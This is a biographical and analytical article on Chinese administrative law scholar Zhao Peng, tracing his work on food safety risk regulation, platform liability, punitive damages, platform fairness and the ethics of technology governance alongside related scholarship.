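# Zhao Peng (赵鹏), administrative law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law

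## Legal training and work on food and health risks, to 2016

Zhao Peng (赵鹏) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies how government should regulate risk. His early work was on food and health; he later turned to internet platforms and then to the ethics of science and technology. In December 2021 he was a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing and head of its Institute of Law-based Government (法治政府研究院), according to the author's note in his article on platforms, *平台公正* (2021). He may have changed posts since. Several Chinese scholars share his name, but readers can identify his work by the CUPL affiliation.

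### Why uncertain harm is awkward for administrative law

Administrative law governs what government bodies may do, what procedures they must follow, and how people can challenge them. It works best when the government's power is clear and the facts are proven. Suppose a statute lets inspectors close any restaurant with rats in the kitchen, and an inspector finds rats and closes one. The owner can go to court, where a judge can decide whether the statute gives inspectors that power, whether the inspector followed the required steps, and whether there were rats.

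Risk regulation is government action to prevent or reduce uncertain harms, whether from food, drugs or new technology. Suppose a few animal studies hint that a common food additive causes cancer after twenty years, but no doctor can trace an illness to it. If the ministry waits for proof, people may eat the additive for two decades, but if it acts now, it may ruin a harmless business on a guess, and a manufacturer who sues will find it hard to refute a suspicion.

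In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, an article on grading risks by severity, Song Hualin (宋华琳) describes one sense of risk as the total damage from a dangerous event multiplied by the probability of that damage in a given period. If a hypothetical additive had a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 illnesses, the expected harm would be 10 illnesses a year. If toxicologists could only place the chance somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 illnesses a year. The low figure might not justify a warning label, while the high one might justify a ban, and the official would have to choose before anyone could narrow the range.

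In *对公共风险的政府规制*, Fu Weigang (傅蔚冈) traces how governments came to regulate risk. For a long time, the main means of controlling risk was lawsuits between private parties, which made people pay for harm after they had caused it. Governments began to intervene in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but risk regulation grew on a large scale only from the 1960s, with bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency. Fu explains the change by distinguishing private risks from public ones. A private risk comes from somebody's intent or negligence, so blame is a sensible guide to who should pay. A public risk comes from an activity that is blameless and generally useful until an accident happens, and Fu argues that the law of compensation lacks the technical means to deal with it. Regulators instead use entry requirements, standards and compulsory disclosure to lower the total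 amount of risk, rather than to do justice in a particular case.

That change of aim makes it harder to hold officials to the law. Zhang Chujia (章楚加, 2021), in *环境风险规制中的民意困局及其破解*, writes about environmental risk, but most of the difficulty also applies to food. Legislators who cannot foresee the danger write vaguer authorisations, which restrain officials less. Officials also justify their decisions by science while the public judges danger in its own way, and a regulator who follows a single logic has trouble in a society with many conflicting interests. Zhang would keep scientific assessment but write public communication and participation into the rules of administrative procedure, so that a fair process partly makes up for what the evidence cannot settle.

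### Degrees and early articles

Zhao took all his law degrees at CUPL. He received his BA in 2003 and both his MA and PhD in 2009, according to *Peng Zhao*, a profile page from the Petrie-Flom Center, the Harvard Law School health law centre where he later spent a year. The center's *Introducing New Blogger Peng Zhao* (2015) gives the same dates, but both pages probably draw on one CV, so the second is weak confirmation of the first. The MA date remains unconfirmed. In China, a master's and a doctorate taken one after the other last about three years each, which would put the MA nearer 2006, though a combined programme could explain the 2009 date.

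Zhao received his doctorate in 2009. On 28 February that year, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passed the country's Food Safety Law, *中华人民共和国食品安全法*. The law's current text has a chapter on monitoring and assessing risk before its chapter on food standards. Over the next six years Zhao wrote more than a dozen articles on food law and the theory of risk regulation. The Petrie-Flom Center lists eleven of his publications from 2010 to 2015, all in Chinese, and nine of them concern risk, food or drugs.

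He first wrote about risk regulation in general. In 2010 he published an article on freedom and security, about the challenge that risk regulation poses to the traditional principles of administrative law. Another covered uncertainty and the precautionary principle, the idea that government may act against a serious danger before science has established it. A third used data from the NPC Standing Committee's inspections of how laws are enforced. In 2011 he published "Knowledge and Legitimacy", on administrative law in a risk society, and an article on the "Chinese-style" dilemma of risk regulation. He then turned to particular cases, writing about food safety standards in 2012, iodised salt and genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 2014, and, in 2015, the framing of food and drugs as matters of living standards and public safety. A 2017 article covered online food sales.

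Zhao also wrote a related book, 《风险社会的行政法回应：以健康、环境风险规制为中心》 (roughly, "The Response of Administrative Law to the Risk Society: Focusing on the Regulation of Health and Environmental Risks"). "Risk society" is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society whose own industry and technology produce its main dangers.

The public evidence in English about Zhao's book and articles is limited to their titles, which show his subjects and occasionally his positions. The 2012 title, for instance, calls for food standards to return from "dual goals" to safety, so he evidently thought the standards had come to serve a second goal. The titles do not show how he justified action before proof or what limits on official power he proposed. Other Chinese administrative lawyers wrote about the same problems, and their work offers a way to examine the disputes he joined.

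### Expert knowledge and the case of iodised salt

Judging by its title, the salt article in the *Peking University Law Journal* examines the influence of policy preferences on risk assessment and the legal regulation of that influence, using the assessment of iodised salt as its example. So Zhao seems to have started from the premise that policy can influence an apparently scientific exercise.

Iodine suits the purpose because a deficiency causes goitre and can damage a developing child's brain, while an excess can disturb the thyroid. Adding iodine to salt protects people who would otherwise get too little, but also raises the intake of people who already get plenty.

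Under the National Health Commission's *食品安全风险评估管理规定* (2021), China's current rules for such work, a risk assessment is an estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely a hazard in food is to harm health and how severe the harm would be. It has four main parts. Applied to salt, they would go roughly as follows (this is the general method, and Zhao's article may well proceed differently):

- Hazard identification: assessors work out which illnesses too much iodine can cause.
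- Hazard characterisation: they estimate the daily dose at which those illnesses begin to appear.
- Exposure assessment: they measure how much iodine people take in from salt, seafood and drinking water.
- Risk characterisation: they combine the dose and the intake to estimate how many people are in danger, and how badly.

Assessors have to make choices at every step. They will tend to find a case for less iodine if they study only excess, but may find a case for keeping the programme if they also count deficiency. A national average can hide a coastal county where people eat seafood every day. None of these choices is a scientific error, but a ministry that has promoted iodised salt for years will prefer some of them to others. It matters a good deal who makes them, because the National Health Commission treats the result as the scientific basis for food standards and for temporary limits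 on harmful substances. Where the data cannot support all four steps, the rules allow a looser "risk judgement" from whatever data exist, which leaves more room for preference.

In *美国规制决策中的同行评审*, a study of peer review in American regulation, Cheng Xiezhong (成协中) explains why ordinary legal challenges catch so little of this. Disputes over food, drugs or the environment are usually about whether the science is reliable and whether the agency has ignored, understated or exaggerated it, rather than whether the agency had the power to act or followed the procedure. Expert advice has become an important source of an agency's legitimacy, and Zhao presumably had this connection in mind when he paired knowledge with legitimacy in 2011. Such advice can also, in Cheng's phrase, serve as a fig leaf for decisions that officials made on other grounds.

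Cheng proposes that outside scientists review the science before the agency relies on it. This would expose weak data and make the process more open. Cheng concedes that it would add cost and delay, could further blur the line between science and policy, and would give politicians someone else to blame. For salt, weak data seems to me the smaller part of the problem.

A reviewer can catch a bad measurement of iodine in drinking water, but a toxicologist has no special authority on how to weigh iodine deficiency in one group against excess iodine in another.

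The public ranks dangers differently from experts. Qi Jiangang (戚建刚, 2009), in *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴*, starts from a study in which the American psychologist Paul Slovic had experts and lay people judge the risks of thirty activities and technologies. Lay people ranked nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-fourth, while experts ranked them twentieth and seventh. Qi wants administrative law to balance the two views, with common standards for risk information, better communication, and adjustments for a danger's qualitative features as well as its size.

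Qi's Chinese example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the frightened public judged the risk better than the experts did. In a survey in May 2003, during the SARS epidemic, 78.7% of respondents agreed that hospitals were the easiest place to catch the disease. Qi contrasts this with the view of medical experts that the risk of infection in hospital was quite low and that SARS was far less deadly than influenza. But SARS killed roughly one in ten of those known to have caught it, a far higher share than seasonal influenza kills, and much of its spread took place in hospitals. This is a reason to want some check on experts as well as on officials.

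### Precaution and its limits

Zhao's articles on precaution and on GMOs deal with how officials make decisions when the evidence is incomplete. The title of the GMO article mentions both the government's responsibility to prevent technological risks and "decision rules", which officials lack in such cases.

Su Yu (苏宇), in *风险预防原则的结构化阐释*, divides the precautionary principle into four necessary parts: an expected harm, some uncertainty about it, a measure to prevent it, and a system of proof. Su then derives four narrower principles: positive authorisation to act, proportionality judged across the measure as a whole, minimax (a term from decision theory for choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad), and reversed proof.

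Ordinarily, a ministry that wants to ban a genetically modified crop must show that it is dangerous, so a company may sell the crop if nobody knows whether it is safe. Reversing the burden of proof requires the company to show that the crop is safe, so the same lack of evidence keeps it off the market. This protects consumers from unknown dangers, but no one can prove that a product will never do any harm, so a ministry that sets the standard of proof high enough can keep any product it dislikes off the market.

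The conditions therefore matter as much as the principle. Su calls for clearer statutory authority to act under uncertainty, proportionality that accounts for the grade or probability of the risk, and measures that officials adjust as knowledge changes. Song makes grading more practical by proposing licences and bans for high risks, lighter tools such as filing and disclosure for low risks, and self-regulation first where the risk is lower still. Song also admits that the indicators have limits and that regulators may neglect risks they have graded as low.

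These proposals are Su and Song's, not Zhao's, but they show the kinds of limit that were open to a scholar with his interests.

### Advice to ministries

By 2015 Zhao was an associate professor at CUPL. One Petrie-Flom Center profile lists him as deputy dean of the Institute of Law-based Government and the other as vice director of CUPL's Center for Government Reform and Development, and he may have held both posts. He was running two research projects funded by the central government, one on food law and one on risk regulation theory, and was deputy secretary general of a committee on government regulation affiliated with the Chinese Association of Administrative Law. CUPL students voted him one of the university's ten most popular teachers for 2013 to 2015.

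Food safety, his best-known subject, was also on the legislative agenda. Lin (2013), in *Taking China's Food Safety Problem Seriously II*, reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, had listed amending the Food Safety Law among its tasks for 2013. That March, the government had raised the food and drug regulator to ministerial rank to replace several agencies with overlapping duties. Lin thought that the 2009 law had never fully dealt with the failure of regulation and that further amendment was therefore inevitable.

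Zhao advised the health authorities on that revision. He sat on an expert commission of the National Health and Family Planning Commission, which took over the Ministry of Health's work in 2013. The Petrie-Flom Center also lists him as a member of a Ministry of Health expert panel on revising the same law, which may be a separate body or the same one under another name.

Legislators first considered the draft bill in June 2014, opened it to public comment throughout July, and took up a second version in December, according to the preface of the NPC Standing Committee's *食品安全法（修订草案二次审议稿）* (2014). They passed the revised law on 24 April 2015. Zhao's membership has no published dates, so it is unclear which of these drafts, if any, he saw.

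Zhao published on the precautionary principle in 2010 and then advised on the 2015 revision of the Food Safety Law. Lu (2016), in *Critical Thinking About the Precautionary Principle in China's Food Safety Law*, considers the revision a real breakthrough because it gave the principle a legal footing that earlier food laws had not. Zhao's seat on a panel shows that the ministry wanted his opinion, but not that he influenced the law. The drafters could have found the principle elsewhere, since, as Su points out, numerous treaties and national statutes already contained it. A written proposal from Zhao that matched a clause in the law, or a ministry's record of accepting one, would be evidence of influence.

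His other advisory role was with the Ministry of Science and Technology, on amendments to the rules for managing laboratory animals. He was still doing this in October 2015, when the Petrie-Flom Center introduced him to its readers. Again, the record does not include any results of his advice.

### The year at Harvard

Zhao spent the academic year 2015–2016 as a visiting scholar at the Petrie-Flom Center, with support from the China Scholarship Council. He studied US food and drug law, health law and bioethics, and joined the Center's blog, *Bill of Health*, to write mainly about Chinese food and drug regulation. He used his research on American regulatory models in several papers and newspaper commentaries on how China could improve its system. According to the Center, its events and a health law workshop run by the Harvard professor I. Glenn Cohen gave him a new interest in the regulation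 of research on human subjects.

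## Internet platforms and private enforcement of public rules, 2016 to 2021

Zhao's year at Harvard ended in 2016, and late that year he published an article on how far the state should make internet platforms police their users. An article on online food sales, then a topical subject, followed in early 2017. Xiao Pinghui (肖平辉) and Luo Jie (罗杰) report in *中国网络食品监管最新立法亮点解读* (2017) that China's food regulator issued measures on investigating illegal online food sales in July 2016, effective that October.

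### Who checks, who pays and who punishes

Platform liability is a large online marketplace's legal responsibility for its sellers' goods, such as homemade sausages that make forty customers ill. Inspectors can't visit millions of online sellers as they can the butchers in one district, but the marketplace already has each seller's name, bank details, sales records and complaints, and it can close a shop in a minute.

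The Food Safety Law, as revised in 2015, requires an online marketplace to register sellers' real names, check their licences, and stop and report any violations it finds. Under the law, the seller or producer compensates customers, but the marketplace shares that liability if its neglect of these duties harms them. It must also pay compensation if it cannot supply the seller's real name, address and contact details. The regulator punishes the seller and can fine a negligent marketplace 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. In practice, the marketplace also punishes sellers, because the contract they accept on joining lets it demote their listings or close their accounts.

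Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟, 2018), in *公法阴影下的避风港*, points out that Chinese private law exempts platforms from checking what their users do, while public law requires them to check. The private-law exemption comes from the "safe harbour" rule in American copyright law. Even so, a court may treat a platform's failure to carry out its public duty as fault in a private lawsuit, and courts may expect more of a platform that checks diligently. Yao wants the two kinds of duty kept separate. Zhao later wrote, in a note to *平台公正*, that Yao's concern deserved serious attention.

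### The limits of private review

Zhao's 2016 article 《私人审查的界限》 ("The Limits of Private Review"), published in *清华法学* (Tsinghua University Law Journal), dealt with trading platforms' administrative liability for user content. Kong Xiangwen (孔祥稳, 2020) relies on it at several points in 《网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思》, a study of how platforms control content, including for the argument that if staff had to check every item, a platform's expenses would rise sharply, information would move more slowly, and large platforms would have a reason to innovate less.

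Due process requires a regulator to give the sausage seller notice, reasons and a chance to reply before punishing her. A marketplace can skip these steps, and Kong, citing Zhao, says this is an important reason why platforms govern so efficiently.

Kong also cites Zhao when comparing China with Europe and the United States, where platforms usually owe a lower duty of care over users' administrative offences than over civil infringements. Kong attributes the difference to evidence, which copyright owners supply when they complain but nobody supplies when the offence is against the public. Platforms therefore have to guess, and they delete too much because they lose little by removing a lawful post but risk a penalty by leaving an unlawful one. In 2017, the national weather service's "yellow" typhoon warning disappeared from social media, reportedly because "yellow" is also Chinese slang for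 pornography. Kong would limit the platform's duty to content that any reasonable person could see was illegal.

《超越平台责任》 ("Beyond Platform Liability"), published in 2017 in the journal of the East China University of Political Science and Law (华东政法大学学报), reconsidered how China regulates online food sales. Zhao seems to have accepted that platforms should have some responsibility, since Kong cites the article in support of using liability as an incentive. Zhao referred back to it in 2018 when he argued that a platform has its own reasons to solve problems that put customers off. Alibaba, for example, had begun spot checks for counterfeits outside its website. Regulators may be able to do less where a platform already has such a motive.

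More recent work suggests that platforms can also be too weak to enforce rules. Huo, Cao and Yan (2026) find that food delivery platforms rely mainly on commercial contracts, which do little to bind, punish or deter merchants and riders. A platform can have both problems at once, since it may close an honest seller's shop without a hearing and still fail to stop a dishonest seller from reopening under a relative's name.

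### The sharing economy

In *平台、信息和个体* ("Platforms, Information and Individuals", 2018), Zhao asked why the sharing economy fits existing law so poorly. He excluded shared bicycles, umbrellas and power banks, because a company buys these in bulk and rents them out by the hour, much as rental firms always have. The remaining activities, such as ride-hailing and home-letting, have three legally relevant features: a platform organises the trade, order depends on information, and individuals deal directly with one another on a large scale.

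Regulators usually direct licences, standards and penalties at companies that hire staff and sell a product. A ride-hailing platform can set fares and dispatch drivers without employing anyone to drive. Supporters say platforms succeed by cutting the cost of finding and dealing with strangers. Critics call the business regulatory arbitrage because, they say, it avoids the rules while creating the harms they were meant to prevent. Zhao thought both could be true and that officials could not know in advance which form of business would prove better. He therefore wanted the law to impose equivalent duties on old and new businesses and favour neither, a principle he took from American scholars and called organisational neutrality.

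He tested the principle on two rules for ride-hailing. National rules capped a car's age at eight years, but some cities had cut the limit to four years or even one. Zhao argued that such a limit discriminates against platforms if the city lets its taxis run for much longer. National rules also make the platform liable as a carrier, as if it ran the cars itself. Zhao thought this unfair to a business built on independent drivers, but he saw that treating the platform as an information service would leave injured passengers to sue drivers who could not pay. He proposed compulsory insurance as an alternative, which would compensate passengers equally well but might weaken the platform's incentive to keep dangerous drivers off the road.

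Ratings, identity checks and location tracking can give strangers some of the assurance that neighbours get from reputation. Zhao accepted that they could replace part of the licensing system for ride-hailing, but not for food, because people often cannot judge its quality even after eating it. A sausage seller's customers, for example, can rate the taste and the delivery but cannot detect bacteria. He also expected platforms to neglect precautions that cost them money or put users off, such as Didi's checks on its drivers, and to neglect harms to outsiders, such as the neighbours of a short-let flat.

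Platforms can also use what they know against their customers, for instance by selling places in search results or charging loyal customers more. Zhao expected artificial intelligence to worsen this conflict, since platforms would know more about their users and be tempted to manipulate their purchases. He suggested that the law give platforms duties of loyalty over user data, similar to a trustee's.

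The scale of direct trade between individuals raises a different problem. The law normally leaves small private arrangements alone, and Zhao thought it should. He cited a case in Nanjing in which more than ten people paid a colleague to cook for them in a rented room, and officials fined them 150,000 yuan for running a food business without a licence. But a platform brings strangers together continuously, so an activity that disturbs hardly anyone when it happens once, such as letting a flat for a weekend, can change a building when a dozen flats are let all year.

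Zhao favoured lighter rules for people using idle resources. He argued that someone who buys a flat to let it is running a business and should follow business rules, with some allowance for its size. Someone who lets their own home while travelling, or fills an empty seat on a drive to work, should have separate and lighter rules, because strict ones would intrude on private life and remove useful choices. Zhao admitted that "idle" is hard to define. A private car may be idle, but using it for hire takes new fuel, road space and labour. He argued that every legal category has borderline cases and that lawmakers have to define categories anyway.

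A more serious problem is that the test is a poor guide to who needs a background check, though it may be sensible for deciding who needs a business licence. Whether a resource is idle has little to do with whether the service is dangerous. In May and August 2018, drivers on Didi's hitch service, which was meant for people with empty seats, killed two women passengers.

Zhao published another article that year in *比较法研究* (Journal of Comparative Law) on how search engines affect the spread of information and how the law should regulate them. Search engines have to rank some results above others, so studying them probably contributed to the doubts about neutrality that he expressed in 2021.

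### Punitive damages

Consumers can also enforce public rules by suing, which Zhao discussed in *惩罚性赔偿的行政法反思* ("Reflection on Punitive Damages from the Perspective of Administrative Law"). The paper appeared in *法学研究* (Chinese Journal of Law), probably in 2019 and certainly by December 2021.

Courts award punitive damages, which exceed the actual loss, to punish a wrongdoer and deter others. Under the Food Safety Law, a buyer of food that breaks safety standards can claim an extra ten times the price or three times the loss, with a minimum of 1,000 yuan, so even a customer who paid 20 yuan for a bad sausage has a reason to sue.

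Zhao saw punitive damages as a response to failed regulation. China had relied heavily on officials to correct misconduct, and their failures had contributed to public accidents and drawn strong criticism. Rewarding private lawsuits brought in more enforcers, but it also produced excessive and inefficient litigation. Professional claimants look for violations and buy the goods to sue. If one of them finds a doubtful ingredient in imported biscuits and buys 10,000 yuan's worth, the claim could reach 100,000 yuan even if the biscuits are harmless. Zhao objected that these claimants exploit unreasonable, inconsistent or vague rules. Because they profit from such rules, they have no reason to overlook them or just give a warning, as an inspector can.

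Zhao wanted courts to become better at controlling private claims, and damages to complement administrative penalties rather than duplicate them. In the standard economics of deterrence, duplication can raise the average penalty above the harm done. If a violation does 1,000 yuan of harm and only one in ten is detected, a seller who pays 10,000 yuan in damages when caught pays an average of 1,000 yuan per violation, which matches the harm. If the regulator adds a 10,000-yuan fine whenever the seller is caught, the average doubles, and some honest sellers may leave the market for fear of making a mistake.

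Zhao added a third form of private enforcement, a lawsuit asking a court to make an agency do its duty. The biscuit buyer could sue the shop, report it to the regulator, and then sue the regulator if it did nothing. Zhao thought China should develop the two kinds of lawsuit together and give them equal attention.

Platforms have introduced similar penalties. Liu Quan (刘权, 2020), in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, describes two merchants who sued the company behind the shopping platform Pinduoduo over its rule that sellers of fakes must pay ten times the price. Both lost. In one case the court held that the rule was not an ordinary contractual penalty and left it to businesses to judge whether the rate was reasonable. Pinduoduo could create this penalty just by changing its terms, without the statute a legislature would have to pass to create punitive damages.

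### Platform fairness

Zhao was still an associate professor when the sharing economy article came out in mid-2018. By December 2021 he was a professor and head of the Institute, supervised doctoral students, and ran CUPL's research centre on the internet and legal regulation (互联网与法律规制研究中心), according to the author's note in *平台公正*. The note lists no advisory work on platform or data law to match his seats on the health authorities' panels.

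*平台公正* is about dominant platforms. Zhao argued that the early internet let users exchange information directly, but that a few companies now stood between them and the internet was becoming centralised again. He wanted the law to strengthen platforms' duty of care over users' illegal acts, such as selling unsafe sausages. He also wanted it to strengthen a universal service obligation, borrowed from telecommunications law, which would require a dominant platform to make its service generally available.

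Internet law had long favoured neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all traffic alike. Zhao gave two reasons why this no longer works for platforms. First, platforms now have several legal duties at once, and a marketplace that must act against unsafe food cannot treat every seller alike. Second, platforms actively match buyers with sellers, so they have to decide which products a customer sees first. This is compatible with his 2018 article, in which he asked lawmakers to be neutral between kinds of business but did not ask platforms to be neutral between users.

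Nor did he think competition law could do the whole job. He questioned whether it had room for the continuous, preventive supervision that some scholars wanted. He also noted that research had found no clear effect on welfare when platforms favoured their own products, which weakens the case for a general ban. His alternative was platform fairness, which makes three demands:

- **Fair differences in service.** A marketplace may treat sellers differently, but only on fair grounds. A failed hygiene test would presumably justify a lower ranking, while selling through a rival website would not.
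- **Due process.** A platform must follow proper procedure when it governs its users. It might suspend the sausages at once, for example, but hear the seller before closing her shop for good.
- **Public ethics.** A platform's services must respect public ethics, which could reach conduct that no specific rule forbids.

Public ethics is the riskiest of the three. Vague standards were already a problem in online content control. Kong found that WeChat's terms for public accounts prohibited content that breached "social morality" and other broad principles, and warned that this widened censorship. Unless someone defines public ethics narrowly, the demand could encourage excessive private review. Zhao had examined the limits of private review in 2016.

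The language of fairness was not new either. In *Neutrality, fairness or freedom*, Bostoen (2018) reports that France had already adopted a law on platform fairness and that the European Commission had ordered Google to apply a form of search neutrality. Zhao cites European proposals in his notes but not Bostoen's article, and he may have reached the idea independently.

### Two other theories of platform power

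Liu starts from the power that platforms have over their users. A platform writes rules, sometimes more than a thousand, punishes users who break them and settles disputes, much as a legislature, an agency and a court would. Liu therefore wants platforms to follow principles taken from public law. They should give users due process and keep penalties proportionate, for example by trying a warning before closing a shop. They should also treat users equally and respect the expectations that their own rules have created.

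Courts would enforce these principles. Liu criticises a case in which the game company NetEase permanently banned a player without warning, and the court accepted the ban because the contract had not promised notice. Liu's later article, *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* (2025), combines the public-law limits with private-law ones, such as the rule against abusing a right.

Zhao and Liu agree on due process, and Zhao cites Liu's proposal on proportionality. But Liu's principles would also protect the sausage seller on a small marketplace, while Zhao's 2021 article concerns only dominant ones. Zhao was also more cautious about treating companies like the state. In the 2018 article he wrote that the law could not hold platforms to the same requirements as public agencies, though it should set minimum requirements where users' basic interests were at stake. But he also calls for universal service and respect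 for public ethics, which Liu's principles do not include.

Gao Wei (高薇) proposes in *平台监管的新公用事业理论* (2021) that the largest platforms be treated as a new kind of public utility, like a railway or a telephone network. A specialist regulator would enforce free competition, non-discrimination and consumer protection. It could demand access to the platforms' algorithms and station officials inside the companies. Gao objects to borrowing proportionality mechanically from administrative law, because a platform's power comes from its private autonomy. She also values private dispute resolution because it is quick and cheap, which is a reasonable argument against giving every suspended seller a full hearing.

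Zhao and Gao both draw on telecommunications law, but they disagree about neutrality. Gao keeps neutrality as a rule, so a platform must be open to all users and must not discriminate between them or interfere with traffic. But Gao also expects platforms to police unfair competition among their sellers, which means treating some sellers worse than others. Zhao's principle handles this better because it allows different treatment when the reason is fair. Gao's rule is easier to enforce, though, because a regulator can more easily see that a marketplace has put its own products first than decide whether it had a fair reason.

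Li Jian (李剑, 2023), in *数字平台管制*, raises an objection that applies to both. Li argues that duties such as non-discrimination and universal service cannot work without measures such as price controls, limits on entry or the separation of a company's businesses. A marketplace ordered to serve everyone could comply but charge small sellers a fee they cannot afford. Zhao's universal service obligation is open to this objection unless something also controls the price. Li would confine regulation to platforms that are natural monopolies, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several.

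Zhao's demand for due process is less open to objection, because it requires no one to set a price. Ma Hui (马辉, 2025) takes a similar approach to platform agreements in *公共性视角下平台协议的法律规制研究*, proposing that platforms draft their rules openly, let users take part, and hear the people affected before applying them.

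## From research ethics to artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

While writing about platforms, Zhao pursued an interest in research ethics he had picked up at Harvard. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, after returning to China in 2016 he began a project on how the country oversees life-sciences research, funded by the National Social Science Foundation. The subject was close to his earlier advice on laboratory animals, but it also raised the question of whether research can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, which seldom comes up in food law.

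No source links a particular article to the grant. Zhao published two articles on the ethics of science and technology in 2022. They may draw partly on the project, but by then six years had passed and his subject had widened from the life sciences to technology in general.

### What ethics review involves

In ethics review, a committee examines a research or development project and can approve it, change it or refuse it. Suppose a hospital wants to test a brain implant on patients with severe depression. The committee would ask whether the patients understand the operation, whether they are free to say no, and whether the likely benefit justifies the danger. It might also ask who will maintain the implants if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The committee often belongs to the hospital proposing the research, so its members may be judging their own colleagues.

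A dishonest researcher can also bypass the committee. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Provincial investigators reported two months later that he had forged the ethics approval.

New measures on life-science and medical research involving humans have since extended ethics review in China to more institutions and more types of research, as Wei Lin (魏琳) and Xu Duo (许多) explain in *解读《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》发展负责任研究与创新* (2024). Wei and Xu also want institutions to teach ethics to students and research managers as well as to scientists.

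Meanwhile, the government was developing a policy for technology as a whole. In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening ethics governance, which set out principles, institutions and ways to put them into practice. In *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* (2023), Cao Xiuying (操秀英), Wang Xing (王星) and Lü Dong (吕栋) describe the document and name artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and human enhancement among the technologies that pose ethical challenges. Zhao's two articles came out five and seven months after the opinions, which made them topical, but he may well have started them before the opinions appeared. There is no evidence that he helped to draft the opinions.

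### From physical harm to human values

Zhao wrote the first article, *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径* ("The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization"), with Xie Yaowen (谢尧雯), an assistant professor at CUPL's institute of law and economics. It appeared in *学术月刊* (Academic Monthly) in August 2022. Zhao alone wrote the second, *科技治理“伦理化”的法律意涵* (roughly, "The Legal Implications of the 'Ethicalisation' of Technology Governance"), which appeared that October in *中外法学*, a journal of Peking University's law school.

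Both articles start from a change in governments' concerns about technology. Regulators used to concentrate on physical risks, such as those to health and the environment, which were Zhao's subject until 2016. In the October article, he writes that regulators now also respond to technology's effects on people's agency, the rules of social interaction and values.

Suppose a company sells schools a headband that measures each pupil's attention and sends the score to the teacher. (The example is not Zhao's.) A safety inspector could test the battery and electrodes and find nothing wrong. But a child who knows the teacher is watching the score may learn to look attentive instead of thinking, and teachers may start to trust the score more than they trust the child. Neither effect would appear in the kind of risk assessment that officials use for food.

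Zhao and Xie argue that the law should not simply treat technology as neutral, because technology carries values. They reject the view that the headband is only a tool and that the law should therefore deal with schools that misuse it and leave the manufacturer alone. The headband's designers had already decided that a number could represent attention and that the teacher, rather than the child, should see it. In October Zhao also called on lawyers to rethink the habit of separating a technology from the way people use it.

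If he is right, officials have a reason to act before anyone has misused anything. Acting early was already awkward with a food additive of doubtful safety, but toxicologists could hope to find out eventually whether it caused cancer. More data on the headband would show how it affects children's behaviour, but parents could still disagree about whether a school should monitor a child's attention at all.

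Zhao acknowledges this difficulty. In the October article he lists three obstacles: the relationship between technology and society is uncertain, technical decisions are hard to open to wider considerations, and ethical positions differ and change over time. He still wants technology governance to become moderately more democratic, with more of society involved.

Zheng Ge (郑戈) reaches a similar position on gene editing in *迈向生命宪制*, but separates factual risks from ethical disputes more sharply. Zheng objects that the usual model of risk regulation confuses the two. Zheng would leave factual questions, such as whether an edit damages the wrong gene, to specialist regulators. For ethical questions, such as whether parents should be able to choose a child's genes, Zheng proposes more transparency, public participation and better ethics review.

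Under Zheng's division, companies could not use a safety test to answer a moral objection, nor could officials present a moral objection as a finding about safety. The division is harder to apply when the factual question itself involves a value judgement, as it did in the assessment of iodised salt.

### Duties in design and rules for use

Zhao warns against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adjust to it. A ministry would make this mistake if it told schools to accept the headbands because every classroom would soon have them. Zhao wants the law to guard against this way of thinking and acting, and to provide institutions that help people adapt to new technology. Determinists also expect people to adapt, but Zhao expects technology to adjust to society as well, through a continuing dialogue between what a technology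 is useful for and what society values.

His proposals cover two stages, which he calls upstream and downstream. Upstream, during research and design, the law would set principles and procedures that make developers consider ethics as part of their work. The headband company might have to consult pupils and teachers before it settled on a design, and record why it chose to send the score to the teacher. The law would not prescribe the right design in advance. This suits a subject on which people disagree and change their minds, but a company could follow every step and still build the same headband.

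Downstream, Zhao wants what he calls responsive regulation of how people use technology. In English-language scholarship, the term usually refers to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 approach, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties if persuasion fails. Zhao may mean this, or only that the law should respond to uses as they appear. Either way, officials could step in if schools began counting attention scores toward pupils' final grades, a use the designers might not have foreseen.

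Zhao and Xie describe the institutions in more detail, proposing a formal system for deliberating about ethics, rules of conduct at several levels, and self-regulation by society under state supervision. Deliberation would lead to guidance with some binding force. For the headband, an industry body might agree after deliberating that only the child should see the score, and a regulator might then check that manufacturers complied.

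A deliberative procedure partly answers the objection that the demand for "public ethics" in his 2021 article on platforms was too vague, because it gives someone the job of defining the term. It does not settle who takes part or how they resolve disagreements, and a regulator could probably control the result by choosing the participants.

### Artificial intelligence

The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in either article's abstract or in the October article's keywords. The argument could easily be applied to AI, for example to a chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a friend, because the worry there is about agency and relationships more than physical injury. Zhao's clearest known comment on AI is still in his 2018 article on the sharing economy, where he expected AI to tempt platforms to manipulate their customers.

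No signed article, interview or official commentary by Zhao on generative AI, AI legislation or ethics review has been found from 2023 to 2026, though some may exist.

Other scholars did take the step from research ethics to AI. *人工智能伦理的法律性质* (2024), an article on the legal nature of AI ethics, compares it with biomedical ethics and derives three conditions for turning it into law. Developers must be able to build the moral rule into the technology, the rule must fit the particular setting, and the procedure must follow the technical process. The third condition is close to Zhao's idea of putting ethical duties into research and design, but this is not evidence of influence, since building ethics into design was a common idea well before 2022.

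Zhao's university is also prominent in the debate on AI legislation. His CUPL colleague Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) led a group of scholars who drafted a model law. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues offered the draft to legislators as suggestions. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI, and lets developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. No source found so far names Zhao Peng as a drafter, though the group includes Zhao Jingwu (赵精武) of Beihang University, who has the same surname.

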